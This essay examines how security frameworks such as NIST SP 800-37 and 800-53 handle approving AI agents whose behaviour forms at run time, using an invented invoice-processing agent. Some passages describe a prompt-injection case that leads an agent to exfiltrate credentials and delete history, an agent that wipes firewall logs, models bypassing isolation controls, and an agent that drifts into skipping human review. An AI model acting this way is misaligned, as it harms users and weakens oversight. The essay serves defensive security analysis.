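# Approving AI agents at deployment: why security frameworks assume predictable systems, and what could replace that assumption

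## What it means to describe a system's behaviour before approving it

Before an organisation starts running a new sensitive computer system, a team usually writes down what the system will do and tests it against that description. The team gives the description and test results to an accountable official, who accepts the remaining risk and lets the system operate. Security specialists call this decision an authorisation. The procedure suits payroll programs and firewalls, whose developers fix the steps in advance. It assumes that people can model, constrain and verify a system's behaviour through policies written beforehand, an assumption that *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) finds throughout traditional security design. That assumption is harder to apply to AI agents, because they choose their steps while they run.

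### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. Definitions vary in wording, but most describe the same construction. The US standards institute NIST describes at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). A language model alone takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or keep anything from one call to the next. The harness is the software around the model that runs its steps, passes it information, keeps its memory and calls its tools. Without the loop that the harness runs, the system "answers once and stops" (*What makes a harness a harness*, 2026).

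*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components. An approving official will care most about the tools, memory and permissions. Each tool is an action the model can request, such as a web search or a database entry. Memory holds notes and records that carry over between steps or sessions. Permissions determine which actions run automatically, which need a person's consent and which the harness refuses.

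The harness makes a considerable difference to what a model achieves. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on a set of 50 programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison did not control for computing effort. In a better-controlled comparison, which held the model and tasks fixed, one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also stresses, and a test report on the model alone does not describe the agent.

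In an invented example, a wholesale firm approves an agent in January that reads suppliers' e-mails and enters their invoices. Its four tools read messages and attachments in the invoices mailbox, look up suppliers and purchase orders, enter invoices in the accounting system, and put questions in a clerk's queue. No tool makes payments or sends e-mail. Once a week the clerk releases payments for the invoices in the system. The harness keeps a file of notes about suppliers (such as "order number is in the footer") and holds any entry above €10,000 until the clerk confirms it.

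Suppose a packaging supplier sends an invoice for €861. The harness combines the agent's standing instructions, the descriptions of the four tools, the supplier's message and any notes on the supplier, and sends all of it to the model as text. The model returns a request to look up the purchase order. The harness checks the request against the permissions, runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The order was for 400 boxes at €2.10 each, or €840. That completes one cycle of observing, choosing and acting. In the next cycle, the model must either enter the invoice or ask the clerk, although nobody at the firm wrote a rule for a €21 difference. The cycles continue until the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

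The whole sequence is the agent's trajectory on that task. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) writes it as

$$\tau = (s_0, a_1, o_1, s_1, \dots, y)$$

where each $s$ is a state of the environment, each $a$ an action that the model proposes, each $o$ the observation that comes back, and $y$ the final decision. For a conventional program, a specification can relate inputs to outputs. For an agent, the same paper proposes a "behavior contract" that names a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining the task or passing it to a person. The firm would accept either an entry or a question to the clerk for the €861 invoice, and several routes lead to each.

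### A claim with four parts

A deployment-time characterisation is a description of how a system will behave. People settle it when they approve the system and rely on it afterwards. A complete one gives the expected behaviour, the conditions of use, the level of confidence in the description and how long it holds.

This is close to established usage. The final draft of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the vocabulary standard for assurance, defines a claim through limits on a property's value, stated conditions, limits on uncertainty and a "duration of applicability". The standard leaves out vocabulary for services that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, and this omission matters because most agents are such services. For AI systems, deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, builds a claim from a failure rate, a declared mix of contexts,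 a confidence level and an expiry.

The wholesale firm's approval description is less elaborate. It fits on half a page:

> The agent reads messages in the invoices mailbox, matches each invoice to a purchase order and enters it in the accounting system. It refers anything it cannot match to the accounts clerk. It does not make payments. It uses the model version, instructions and four tools listed in the annex. It handles invoices in English from suppliers already on file, up to 200 a week. In testing, the agent entered 300 of 300 past invoices correctly. The finance director approved the agent in January.

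The first two paragraphs describe the behaviour and the conditions reasonably well, but a stricter reviewer would want a longer annex. *R-BED* (2026), a proposal for keeping evidence about AI systems up to date, would also require the record to list permissions, memory, data sources and monitoring settings, because test results support claims only about the configuration tested. The firm's annex omits the file of supplier notes, which grows every week.

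The third paragraph gives only a test result, but a statement of confidence can be calculated from it. If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at confidence level $1-\alpha$ is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$. With 300 trials and 95% confidence, this is just under 1%. An agent that passed every trial could therefore still make nearly two wrong entries, on average, in a week of 200 invoices. Even that figure holds only if the 300 old invoices are a fair sample of future ones, and the finance director can't tell from the form whether they are.

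The form gives a start date for the approval but no end date. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) treats how confident to be and whether the evidence still applies today as separate questions. The 1% bound from January may no longer describe the agent in September. A fuller claim on the form might be that the agent makes fewer than one wrong entry in 100, at 95% confidence, on invoices like those in the test, until the end of July or until someone changes the model, instructions or tools.

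Real documents often have the same two gaps. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, find that the standard paperwork for AI evaluations, such as model cards and datasheets, covers how someone produced a score and on what data. They propose adding what they consider missing, "how much to trust the score, for how long". Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, argues more broadly that the instructions and policies governing AI systems carry "implicit permanent validity". The breadth of this claim deserves some caution, because he is promoting his own checklist for such documents and relies on his own survey of regulated sectors. He does identify exceptions in which events, rather than a date, end the approval. Aviation's rules for software tools require a fresh qualification when the tool changes. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508, on his account, requires a safety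 case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) to stay valid throughout the system's life, with defined triggers for checking it again.

The gaps exist partly because the missing parts are hard to supply. A safety case for an advanced AI model may conclude with a yes-or-no claim, such as that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds that it is difficult to attach a graded confidence to such a claim, and that the underlying numbers will often come from experts' subjective judgement. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) advises outside reviewers to ask how long a safety case remains valid, and why. The case it reviews argues that a model is unable to pursue hidden goals. That argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and the review points out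 that developers are actively working to add many of them.

### Three pairs of ideas

People discussing whether an agent's behaviour can be characterised often confuse "deterministic" with "predictable". A system is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output, and predictable if someone can say beforehand what it will do. A random number generator that uses electrical noise to draw whole numbers from 1 to 6 is not deterministic. Nobody can predict its next draw, but its maker can say with great confidence that every draw will be in that range and that about a sixth of a long run will be fours. It is also common for a system to be deterministic but unpredictable to some people. For example, if a generator computes its numbers from a secret starting value, someone who doesn't know that value can't predict the next number.

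Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same e-mail can lead the invoice agent to different actions on different days. Zietsman gives this as one reason why aviation's certification methods, which depend on repeatable tests, do not carry over to AI systems. But an official can still approve or refuse an agent based on how often it succeeds. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed three times running with probability $0.75^3$, or about 42%. Unfamiliar e-mails are a harder problem than randomness. Even if an engineer removed the randomness from the invoice agent, the firm would still not know what it does with an e-mail unlike any in the test. The number generator's range follows from its construction, while the agent's error rate depends partly on what suppliers write, which could be anything.

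Predicting what an agent will do is also different from limiting its reach, meaning everything it is technically able to read, change or contact. A bank cannot predict how much a customer will withdraw from a cash machine tomorrow, but if it sets a daily limit of €500, it knows the most the customer can take. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, draws a similar distinction between an agent's layers: the model and harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, whereas the agent's surroundings and tool access are suited to conventional controls and can determine how far the damage spreads.

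The firm's form does not distinguish predictions from bounds. "It does not make payments" could mean that the agent never tried to pay anyone in testing, or that it has no means of paying. The first reading is a prediction that only tests can support, while the second is a bound that a technician can check by going through the agent's tools and access rights. Here the agent has no means of paying, so the bound holds however the model reacts to an e-mail demanding an urgent transfer. The agent could still cause harm within its limits by entering a forged invoice, which the clerk could then pay in the weekly run. Gertler and colleagues make this point more generally by distinguishing the sandbox, the technical boundary around an agent, from the agent's permissions. A program can stay inside an intact sandbox and still destroy the files it finds there. Bounds also depend on the software that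 enforces them. Gertler and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its models bypassed isolation controls during internal security tests in July 2026.

The last distinction is between a flaw in a system and an unforeseen use of a sound one. ISO/IEC/IEEE's vocabulary defines a fault as an inability to perform as required because of the system's internal state. A mail-merge program that correctly addresses 5,000 letters has no fault in this sense, even if a fraudster uses it to print false demands. Agents can produce unforeseen results like this without anyone misusing them. In a test Anthropic describes, its model Opus 4.5 had to book a flight under an airline's written policy. The model found a loophole in the policy and failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, got the customer a better result. NIST covers the harmful version by listing, as a separate risk, models that threaten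 security even though nobody has tampered with them.

Some cases are hard to classify. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical programmer who asks an agent to summarise reported problems in a software project. One report contains hidden instructions. Planting instructions in material an agent will read is called prompt injection. The agent follows them, reading the programmer's credentials, sending them to a stranger and deleting the project's history. Each step was an ordinary action that the agent had the power to take. Chen and colleagues blame the design, which gives tools with wide powers to a model that outside text can influence, rather than a "localized implementation bug".

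By the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, whether such an agent is faulty depends on what its owners required of it. If the wholesale firm's form required the agent to ignore instructions in suppliers' e-mails, obeying one would be a fault for the firm to repair. The form has no such requirement. It also doesn't cover staff expenses, so if the clerk starts forwarding expense claims to the mailbox because the agent handles paperwork well, a technician who inspects the agent will find nothing broken. The firm would have to amend the description or stop the clerk.

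## Where security frameworks rely on predictable behaviour, and where they do not

A US federal agency that wanted to run the wholesale firm's invoice agent would need more than half a page of description. Most federal systems must go through the procedure in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018), which other organisations can adopt voluntarily. After some preparation, the agency categorises the system, selects controls, puts them in place, assesses them, authorises the system and monitors it. A control is any safeguard, from a password rule to a locked server room. Agencies usually choose theirs from a companion catalogue of nearly 500 pages, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020).

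Critics often call both documents static because, they say, an organisation describes a system once, gets a signature and carries on as though nothing will change. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what people must know about a system before they approve it and what they must keep checking afterwards.

### What NIST asks for before authorisation

If the wholesale firm follows SP 800-37, it starts by describing the system. NIST suggests including the system's purpose, its hardware and software, its interfaces, the information that flows through it, the other systems it connects to, and its users and their access rights. The firm can supply all of this for an agent with one mailbox and four tools. The description covers the system's structure, not what the agent will do when an invoice is €21 too high, so a technician can write it even if the agent's choices are unpredictable. An agent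 that browses the open web or installs its own tools would be harder to describe, because nobody could list its connections beforehand.

The firm then rates the system by the harm that would follow if its information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable. In the simpler of NIST's two methods, the most sensitive type of information sets the rating for the whole system. If supplier names rate "low" and bank details "moderate", the agent is a moderate-impact system. The firm can do this without predicting the agent's behaviour, since the harm from a leak is the same whatever caused it. But it needs to know every type of information the agent will handle. Once the clerk starts forwarding expense claims, the mailbox may contain health information, such as a physiotherapist's bill, that the rating did not take into account.

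The best textual support for the critics comes in the next step, when the firm selects and documents its controls. The documentation should include "planned inputs, expected behavior, and expected outputs where appropriate". In context, NIST is describing the controls, typically those built into hardware, software or firmware, although the same passage also mentions expectations about the system's functionality. Out of context, the phrase sounds like a demand for a complete specification, which nobody can write for an agent. The firm's hold on entries above €10,000 is one of these built-in controls. Its input is an entry's amount, its behaviour is to compare that amount with 10,000, and its output is a hold or a release. The harness makes the comparison, so the model's unpredictability doesn't affect how the control behaves.

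The agent's instruction to refer unmatched invoices to the clerk is different. If the finance director counts it as a control, its "expected behavior" depends on how the model reads each e-mail, and the firm can offer only a success rate from testing. SP 800-37 therefore relies on predictable controls far more than on a predictable system. Agents are a problem for it mainly where the model's own judgement serves as a control.

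Once the controls are in place, assessors check whether they work as intended and produce the desired result. A senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. NIST (2021) says in its FAQ on this step that the purpose is organisational accountability. The official cannot delegate the decision, and NIST accepts that some risk will always remain. An official can therefore lawfully authorise an agent with a known error rate if they are willing to answer for it.

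The authorisation also includes terms and conditions and either an end date or a schedule of reviews. The firm's form has neither an end date nor a review schedule, so it would not meet this requirement. Zietsman's complaint that the documents governing AI systems have no expiry is therefore wrong about this framework, at least as NIST wrote it.

### Baselines and changes

The configuration controls in SP 800-53 depend more on advance knowledge. Staff record an approved configuration, called the baseline, and judge later changes against it. *CM-2 Baseline Configuration* covers this record, and *CM-3 Configuration Change Control* covers how an organisation approves changes. The table applies these and three related controls to the invoice agent.

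| Control | What staff must know beforehand | NIST's wording | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-2, baseline configuration | The approved components, connections and procedures | "documented, formally reviewed, and agreed-upon specifications" | Model version, instructions, four tools, €10,000 limit |
| CM-3, change control | Which kinds of change need approval | "systematic proposal, justification, implementation, testing, review, and disposition" | A fifth tool needs approval, but a new supplier note might not |
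| CM-4, impact analysis | How a change could affect security | "prior to change implementation" | How a new model will treat the same e-mails |
| CM-6, configuration settings | The tightest settings that still allow the work | "most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements" | Access to the invoices mailbox and no other |
| CM-7, least functionality | Which functions the work requires | "mission essential capabilities" | No tool for payments or sending e-mail |

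CM-6 and CM-7 suit agents well because they limit what a system can do without requiring anyone to predict what it will do. In a stricter version of CM-7, the organisation blocks every program except those on an approved list. The block works the same way whether the request comes from an accounting package or a language model.

Impact analysis is more difficult. When a developer changes a conventional program, an engineer can often read the altered lines and trace their effects. If the firm replaces the agent's model, there are no comparable lines to read, so someone has to run the old invoices through the new model and compare the results. NIST provides for this kind of work in two optional additions to CM-4. One has staff try changes in a separate test environment, and the other has them verify afterwards that the affected controls still function. The control is therefore still usable,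 but it relies on a sample of test results, with a margin of error, instead of an engineer's reasoning.

The agent's file of supplier notes is the hardest part to fit into the catalogue. Another control, CM-5, allows only "qualified and authorized individuals" to initiate changes to a system. The agent adds notes without asking anyone, and a note such as "this supplier's prices often rise slightly" could alter how it handles the next invoice. Organisations following conventional practice would probably treat the file as data, like the entries in an address book, and leave it outside change control, even though it affects the agent's behaviour more like a setting does.

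NIST's catalogue allows the firm to put the notes under change control. Many of its controls have blanks where the organisation fills in how often a review happens or what it covers. The firm could declare the notes part of the baseline and have the clerk review them every Friday. But a firm that filled in the blanks as it would for a payroll program could comply with every control and still overlook the notes.

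The international standard ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls and audits them, and repeats these steps at intervals or when something significant changes. An auditor certifies this management process, so the certificate is not a prediction of how any particular system will behave.

Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, comes much closer to characterising a system at deployment. A developer writes down the security functions a product provides, a laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and the resulting certificate covers a particular version in a particular configuration. A laboratory could use this process to evaluate the software that enforces an agent's permissions. It would struggle to evaluate the agent's judgement about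 which invoices look suspicious, because the developer would have nothing definite to write down.

### Are the frameworks static?

The monitoring step in NIST's framework accounts for change, so the framework is not static. "Systems and environments of operation are in a constant state of change," NIST writes, and its examples include upgrades, staff turnover and a move to new premises. It also warns that changes by external providers can be difficult to detect, a familiar worry for anyone who rents a model from an AI company. After authorisation, the organisation has to keep assessing all its controls, update its plans as it learns of new risks, and report the system's condition to the authorising official.

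NIST lets organisations go further and adopt ongoing authorisation if their monitoring is "sufficiently robust and mature", which they largely judge for themselves. The approval then has no end date. The official reviews current information on a fixed schedule and decides each time whether the risk is still acceptable. Particular events can also trigger reports, and the official can withdraw the approval. An agency that treats the first signature as final is failing to follow the framework.

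A narrower criticism is valid because a system can make worse choices without setting off any of the checks NIST describes. The monitoring in NIST's guidance mostly covers changes to the system and its surroundings, and whether the controls still work. The control catalogue adds system monitoring (SI-4), under which staff look for attacks and unauthorised use.

Suppose that in March the invoice agent stops asking the clerk about small price differences. Its notes record that the clerk approved the last six, and the model treats those approvals as a precedent. Nobody has changed the model, the instructions or the tools. The €10,000 hold still works, and the agent has permission to make each entry. If the finance director reviews the authorisation every 13 weeks, the agent could process 2,600 invoices between reviews, and the next report might accurately list no failed controls or unauthorised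 changes.

If the firm tracked the share of mismatched invoices that reach the clerk, it would notice. NIST leaves organisations free to choose such a measure, but its monitoring tasks do not specifically call for recording the choices a system makes within its permissions. The omission is reasonable for conventional software, because if a payroll program and its surroundings haven't changed, its behaviour probably hasn't either. The invoice agent's configuration is much weaker evidence of its behaviour, because the agent also responds to its own notes and to whatever suppliers send.

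### Normal behaviour and fixed roles

Anomaly detection looks at activity directly, but it may not fill the gap. A monitoring program learns what a system normally does and raises an alarm when the system does something else. Unified Compliance, a company that catalogues regulatory requirements, quotes 2021 guidelines under which financial institutions should keep "a baseline profile of each IT system's routine activities". The institution compares the system's activity with this profile to find anomalies.

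In a simple version, the program records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of some measure, and raises an alarm when a new value $x$ satisfies

$$|x - \mu| > 3\sigma$$

If the invoice agent makes four tool requests per invoice on average, with a standard deviation of one, the alarm sounds at eight requests or more. An order that arrived in nine separate deliveries could need a dozen requests and trigger a false alarm. A forged invoice that quotes a genuine order number might need the usual four requests and pass unnoticed.

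All detectors make such errors, but they are easier to limit for a program that follows a fixed sequence. Its profile can be narrow, and a departure from it probably means a fault or an intruder. An agent's steps vary, so the firm must either tolerate more false alarms or widen the limits and miss more faults and intruders. The guidelines also call for institutions to review and update their profiles regularly. This is sensible, but if the agent gradually stops consulting the clerk, an update may record the change as normal.

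In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from spring 2026, the cyber security agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) describe a further weakness. An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can act under an identity that other systems trust, so detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss the deception until something clearly abnormal happens.

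Role-based access control gives everyone in a role, such as "accounts clerk", the same fixed set of permissions. This assumes that the administrator who sets them knows what the work requires and can trust the holder to use them for that work. The role limits an agent as firmly as it limits a person, but an agent may use a legitimate permission for a purpose that the administrator never considered.

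The Five Eyes guidance illustrates this with a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad permission to alter files. An employee from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying security records. The access check allows this because the agent's role covers changes to those files. Much of the blame belongs to whoever gave a patching agent such wide access, and a narrower role would have protected the logs. But even with a well-defined role, the access check would not establish whether the employee was entitled to make the request.

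The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some systems check permissions only once, at start-up, and keep relying on the result. An attacker who later takes over a component can exploit the old "allow" decision. The agencies suggest checking each action when the agent requests it, which existing access systems can do if their owners configure them to.

The Frontier Model Forum finds a similar assumption in common digital identity standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a user authorise an application to act in another service, for example to read a calendar. According to the Forum, the designers of these standards assumed "predictable application behavior" and a single authenticated person or machine behind each request. An agent complicates both assumptions. When an e-mail from a supplier prompts the invoice agent to look something up, the accounting system receives an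 authorised request from the agent, with no indication that the supplier's e-mail prompted it.

### New frameworks or adapted ones

In *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Arora and Hastings (2025) conclude from problems like these that agents need their own framework. They argue that existing AI security frameworks do not adequately deal with systems that make decisions continuously and autonomously, and that an agent's unpredictable adaptations make its security and compliance hard to verify once it is in use. The frameworks they criticise include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (a separate document from SP 800-37), the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, which requires a check before high-risk systems go on sale. They do not name SP 800-37 or SP 800-53 among them, so their argument does not automatically apply to NIST's security texts.

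Arora and Hastings propose a replacement with seven layers of protection. It includes some measures specific to AI, such as defences against poisoned training data, but also network segmentation, multi-factor authentication and audit logs, which security teams have used for decades. They evaluated the framework by matching its layers to the attackers' tactics in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of threats to AI systems. This can show that every listed tactic has a layer assigned to it, but not whether any of the layers would stop an attack.

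The Five Eyes agencies give nearly the opposite advice. They want organisations to manage AI security "within established cyber security frameworks" because they consider AI systems to still be IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats. An organisation that handled agents separately would risk applying its access rules and incident procedures inconsistently.

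Yet the agencies accept much of the critics' account of the problem. They write that unpredictable behaviour makes it "difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment", that the relevant standards are immature and that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which suggests they do not think existing frameworks make agents safe enough for sensitive work.

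The Frontier Model Forum, which divides an agent into layers, considers frameworks such as SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 still relevant to securing the infrastructure, but finds that traditional approaches were not designed for failures in the model and harness. The Forum's members stand to gain from a conclusion that lets customers deploy agents under familiar rules. Still, this division is broadly consistent with NIST's texts, which work well for access limits but poorly for a model's judgement.

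That division is too simple for the harness, which has both predictable and unpredictable parts. The invoice agent's harness enforces the €10,000 hold as predictably as a firewall rule, but the notes it saves and feeds back to the model are not predictable. An assessor would do better to ask whether each safeguard, wherever it sits, is enforced by ordinary software or depends on how the model behaves. Existing frameworks need little change to handle safeguards that software enforces. For those that depend on the model, an organisation needs evidence about the agent's behaviour, and neither NIST text explains how to collect it.

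### NIST's work on agents

NIST has chosen to adapt its existing catalogue of controls to AI, and in August 2025 it released a concept paper on "control overlays". *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance tailored from a standard baseline. NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. An organisation approving an agent could then start with a list made for agents instead of adapting a general one itself.

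On 8 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also asked the public for information about agent security, and it accepted comments until 9 March. The request covered agents that make lasting changes outside themselves, as the invoice agent does when it enters an invoice in the accounts. NIST asked whether there are ways in which existing cybersecurity best practices "may not be appropriate" for agents. It also asked how updating an agent differs from updating traditional software, and what makes agents hard to monitor by traditional methods. The questions show that NIST considered the suitability of existing practice an open matter.

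NIST has made slow progress on the overlays for agents. Also on 8 January, it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, the kind of system that might estimate a borrower's chance of default. It asked for initial comments by 13 February to consider for a first public draft. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October 2026. It still lists the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposals, and the predictive outline is the only overlay text it offers. For now, organisations that want to apply SP 800-53 to an agent must do the tailoring themselves.

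According to the page's most recent entry, NIST has renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). It did so because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The five proposed overlays correspond to those of 2025, and the one for ordinary predictive models is now titled "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive SI", so the new name does not mean that NIST has turned to more advanced systems. NIST has not changed its earlier publications, so anyone looking for its work on agents will need to search under both names.

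## The argument that an agent cannot be fully described in advance

Wherever a safeguard depends on the model, organisations that tailor NIST's catalogue themselves will need evidence of how the agent behaves. Some security specialists doubt that tests before approval can provide that evidence. *Managing Malevolent AI Agents*, a blog post from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, puts this most bluntly, arguing that one-off assurance "breaks down completely" if agents can adapt and work around constraints.

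Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An official approves a system on the strength of a description of how it will behave.
2. An agent assembles its behaviour while it runs, from its instructions, the content it retrieves, the results its tools return and its memory.
3. No feasible set of tests covers the combinations that can arise in use.
4. So the description cannot support the approval.

Premise 1 fits Common Criteria, which certifies a product against a written description of its functions, better than it fits NIST's approach, which lets an official authorise a system with a known error rate. Premise 2 is close to the definition of an agent.

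The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which can be understood in two ways. If covering the combinations means trying each one, the premise is true, but it is also true of nearly every program that officials already approve. If it means trying a representative sample, the premise, if true, would seriously weaken the case for one-time approval. Whether it is true in that second sense depends on the agent and on who can influence what it reads.

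### Behaviour that takes shape at run time

Chen and colleagues give one of the two fullest statements of the argument, listing four assumptions that they think agents break. The first, complete specification, is that somebody can define acceptable behaviour precisely before deployment. But an agent's behaviour also depends on retrieved content, tool results, changing memory and users' requests, which are often vague. The second is that tests, reviews and formal analysis can verify a system before release. They write that for agents with open-ended tasks, no limited set of tests "can rule out unsafe behavior under novel inputs and compositions".

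Conventional security also treats failure as an exception, whereas Chen and colleagues expect misuse and partial compromise to occur during the normal operation of agents that have broad powers and carry out long chains of actions. Finally, conventional security assumes stable delegation, in which a known person gives a program definite authority. An agent's authority, however, passes from the user through the model, memory and tools to the host computer, and its meaning can shift along the way.

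Of the four assumptions, only those about specification and verification bear directly on premise 3. An official can accept a known rate of failure, and unclear delegation is mainly a reason to record who asked for what. Chen and colleagues also base the assumptions on reasoning rather than measurement, and present them as background to a review of 50 papers. Of those papers, 37 were preprints and only one reported direct experience of deployment.

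*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which nobody could have specified an agent's permissions in advance. A developer who builds an Android app for a fixed set of tasks can list the permissions it needs when a user installs it, and a reviewer can check the list against the code. But a user might ask a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. Both sets of permissions depend on requests made after the agent was approved. A second model could predict the permissions for each request, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) rejects this solution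 because the predictor would also be unpredictable.

The wholesale firm's invoice agent is closer to the Android app because it has one job, four tools, and permissions that stay the same from one e-mail to the next. Premise 2 therefore applies more to some agents than to others.

In a small experiment for *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) had an agent follow the documentation of 39 published "skills", packages of instructions that agents can install. Only two of the 144 commands it ran appeared word for word in the documentation. This is a strict comparison, since a different file name is enough to prevent a match, and Taneja and Weber work for a company that makes software for checking agents' actions. Still, someone who had approved the documentation line by line would have read almost none of the exact commands that ran.

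Spacecraft and industrial controllers have operated without step-by-step direction for decades. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes them from AI agents because they adapt "within structures fixed at design time". Engineers specified their possible states and actions before switching them on. An AI agent works from a picture of its surroundings that is incomplete and partly implicit in the model.

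Web browsers are a more awkward precedent, which Christodorescu and colleagues raise themselves. A browser runs scripts that its makers have never seen, from whatever page the user opens. Browser makers confine pages with rules about which scripts may load and what data they can read, without describing in advance what every page will do, and organisations have approved browsers on that basis for many years. Christodorescu and colleagues say agents lack two things that make this confinement work: a reliable way to tell where an instruction came from, and a boundary around outside instructions that holds whatever the model does.

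### Too many combinations to test

The other full statement of this argument is *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in reply to NIST's request for comments. It compares agents with traditional software on four points.

| | Traditional software | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
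| Specification | Explicit logic defines behaviour. Developers can see the decision boundaries and test them exhaustively. | Billions of parameters define behaviour. Outputs vary, and nobody can observe the boundaries directly. |
| Traceability | Engineers can trace behaviour to particular lines of code. | Engineers have no chain of cause and effect to inspect. |
| Detection | Failures and break-ins usually leave distinct traces. | Failures may look like legitimate output. |
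| Patching | Developers can repair a flaw line by line and confirm the repair by testing. | Flaws are harder to reproduce, and retraining may not remove them. |

The rows on traceability, detection and patching concern what happens after something goes wrong. They fit the model better than the whole agent. The invoice agent's harness can log every tool request, so a technician can see that the agent entered an invoice before looking up the order, even if nobody can say why. The firm can then add a check to the harness without retraining the model.

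The row on specification matters most for the argument, and its claim about traditional software is too strong. Suppose an agent has 20 tools, takes 30 steps and can use any tool at any step. The number of possible tool sequences is

$$20^{30} = 10^{30 \times \log_{10} 20} \approx 10^{39}$$

Testing every sequence would take more than $10^{22}$ years at a billion tests a second. The count includes many sequences that no sensible agent would choose. It also leaves out each tool's inputs and outputs, which could make the true number far larger.

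Yet even a simple routine that adds two 64-bit whole numbers accepts $2^{128}$ pairs of inputs, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, which is a third of the agent's total. Organizations approve payroll programs that rely on such routines even though nobody tests every pair.

A small count does not make an agent predictable either. With four tools and its usual four requests per invoice, the invoice agent has only $4^4 = 256$ possible sequences. A technician could test all of them and still know little about how the agent treats an unusual e-mail.

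Testers of ordinary software have always had to choose their cases. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 240 documented testing practices, explains that testers group inputs that should produce the same kind of behaviour, test a representative of each group and add cases at the edges.

If the wholesale firm used a conventional program that referred any invoice more than 2% above its order, the limit for an €840 order would be €856.80. By testing invoices of €856.80 and €856.81, the firm could learn a great deal about how the program handles all other invoices for that order, because the program compares only two numbers. The agent reads the whole message, so a sentence such as "your buyer agreed the new price on Tuesday" might change what it does with the same €861 invoice. The firm does not know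 which features of an e-mail affect the model's decision, so it cannot be confident that the agent will handle two similar e-mails the same way.

In a military example from Richard and colleagues, a planning agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main force, an hour before an attack. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "unit reassignment" and might sample only the harmless one. They conclude that the difficulty is "less a larger input space than weaker specifiability". They infer this from the properties of agents and testing methods, without experiments of their own, but unlike the count of sequences, it identifies a real difference between agents and ordinary software.

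Conventional programs also allow proofs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a target of at most one failure in a billion runs. Testing alone would need about three billion runs without a failure. Now suppose engineers prove the program correct everywhere except in a region that accounts for a share $w$ of its use. The overall failure rate is then

$$w \times p_R$$

where $p_R$ is the failure rate inside the region. If $w$ is one in a million, the engineers need only show that $p_R$ is below one in a thousand, and about 3,000 clean tests inside the region will do that. Engineers can prove things about parts of an agent's harness, such as the firm's hold on entries above €10,000. They have no comparable proof of how a language model will read an e-mail. For the model, they have to rely on samples.

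### What a clean test record supports

Sampling can work well because a very large number of sequences may lead to only a few kinds of outcome. The invoice agent can enter an invoice correctly, enter it wrongly, refer it to the clerk or stop without doing any of these. The finance director may not care which sequence it follows if wrong entries are rare enough.

The 1% bound from the firm's 300 successful tests depends on this idea. If the agent fails on a share $p$ of tasks, it passes 300 independent tests with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. The bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%, which is about 0.0099.

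*CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with control systems that learn by trial and error, uses the same formula to show that about 45 clean runs can certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. Taneja and Weber calculate that after only ten clean approvals, the true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%.

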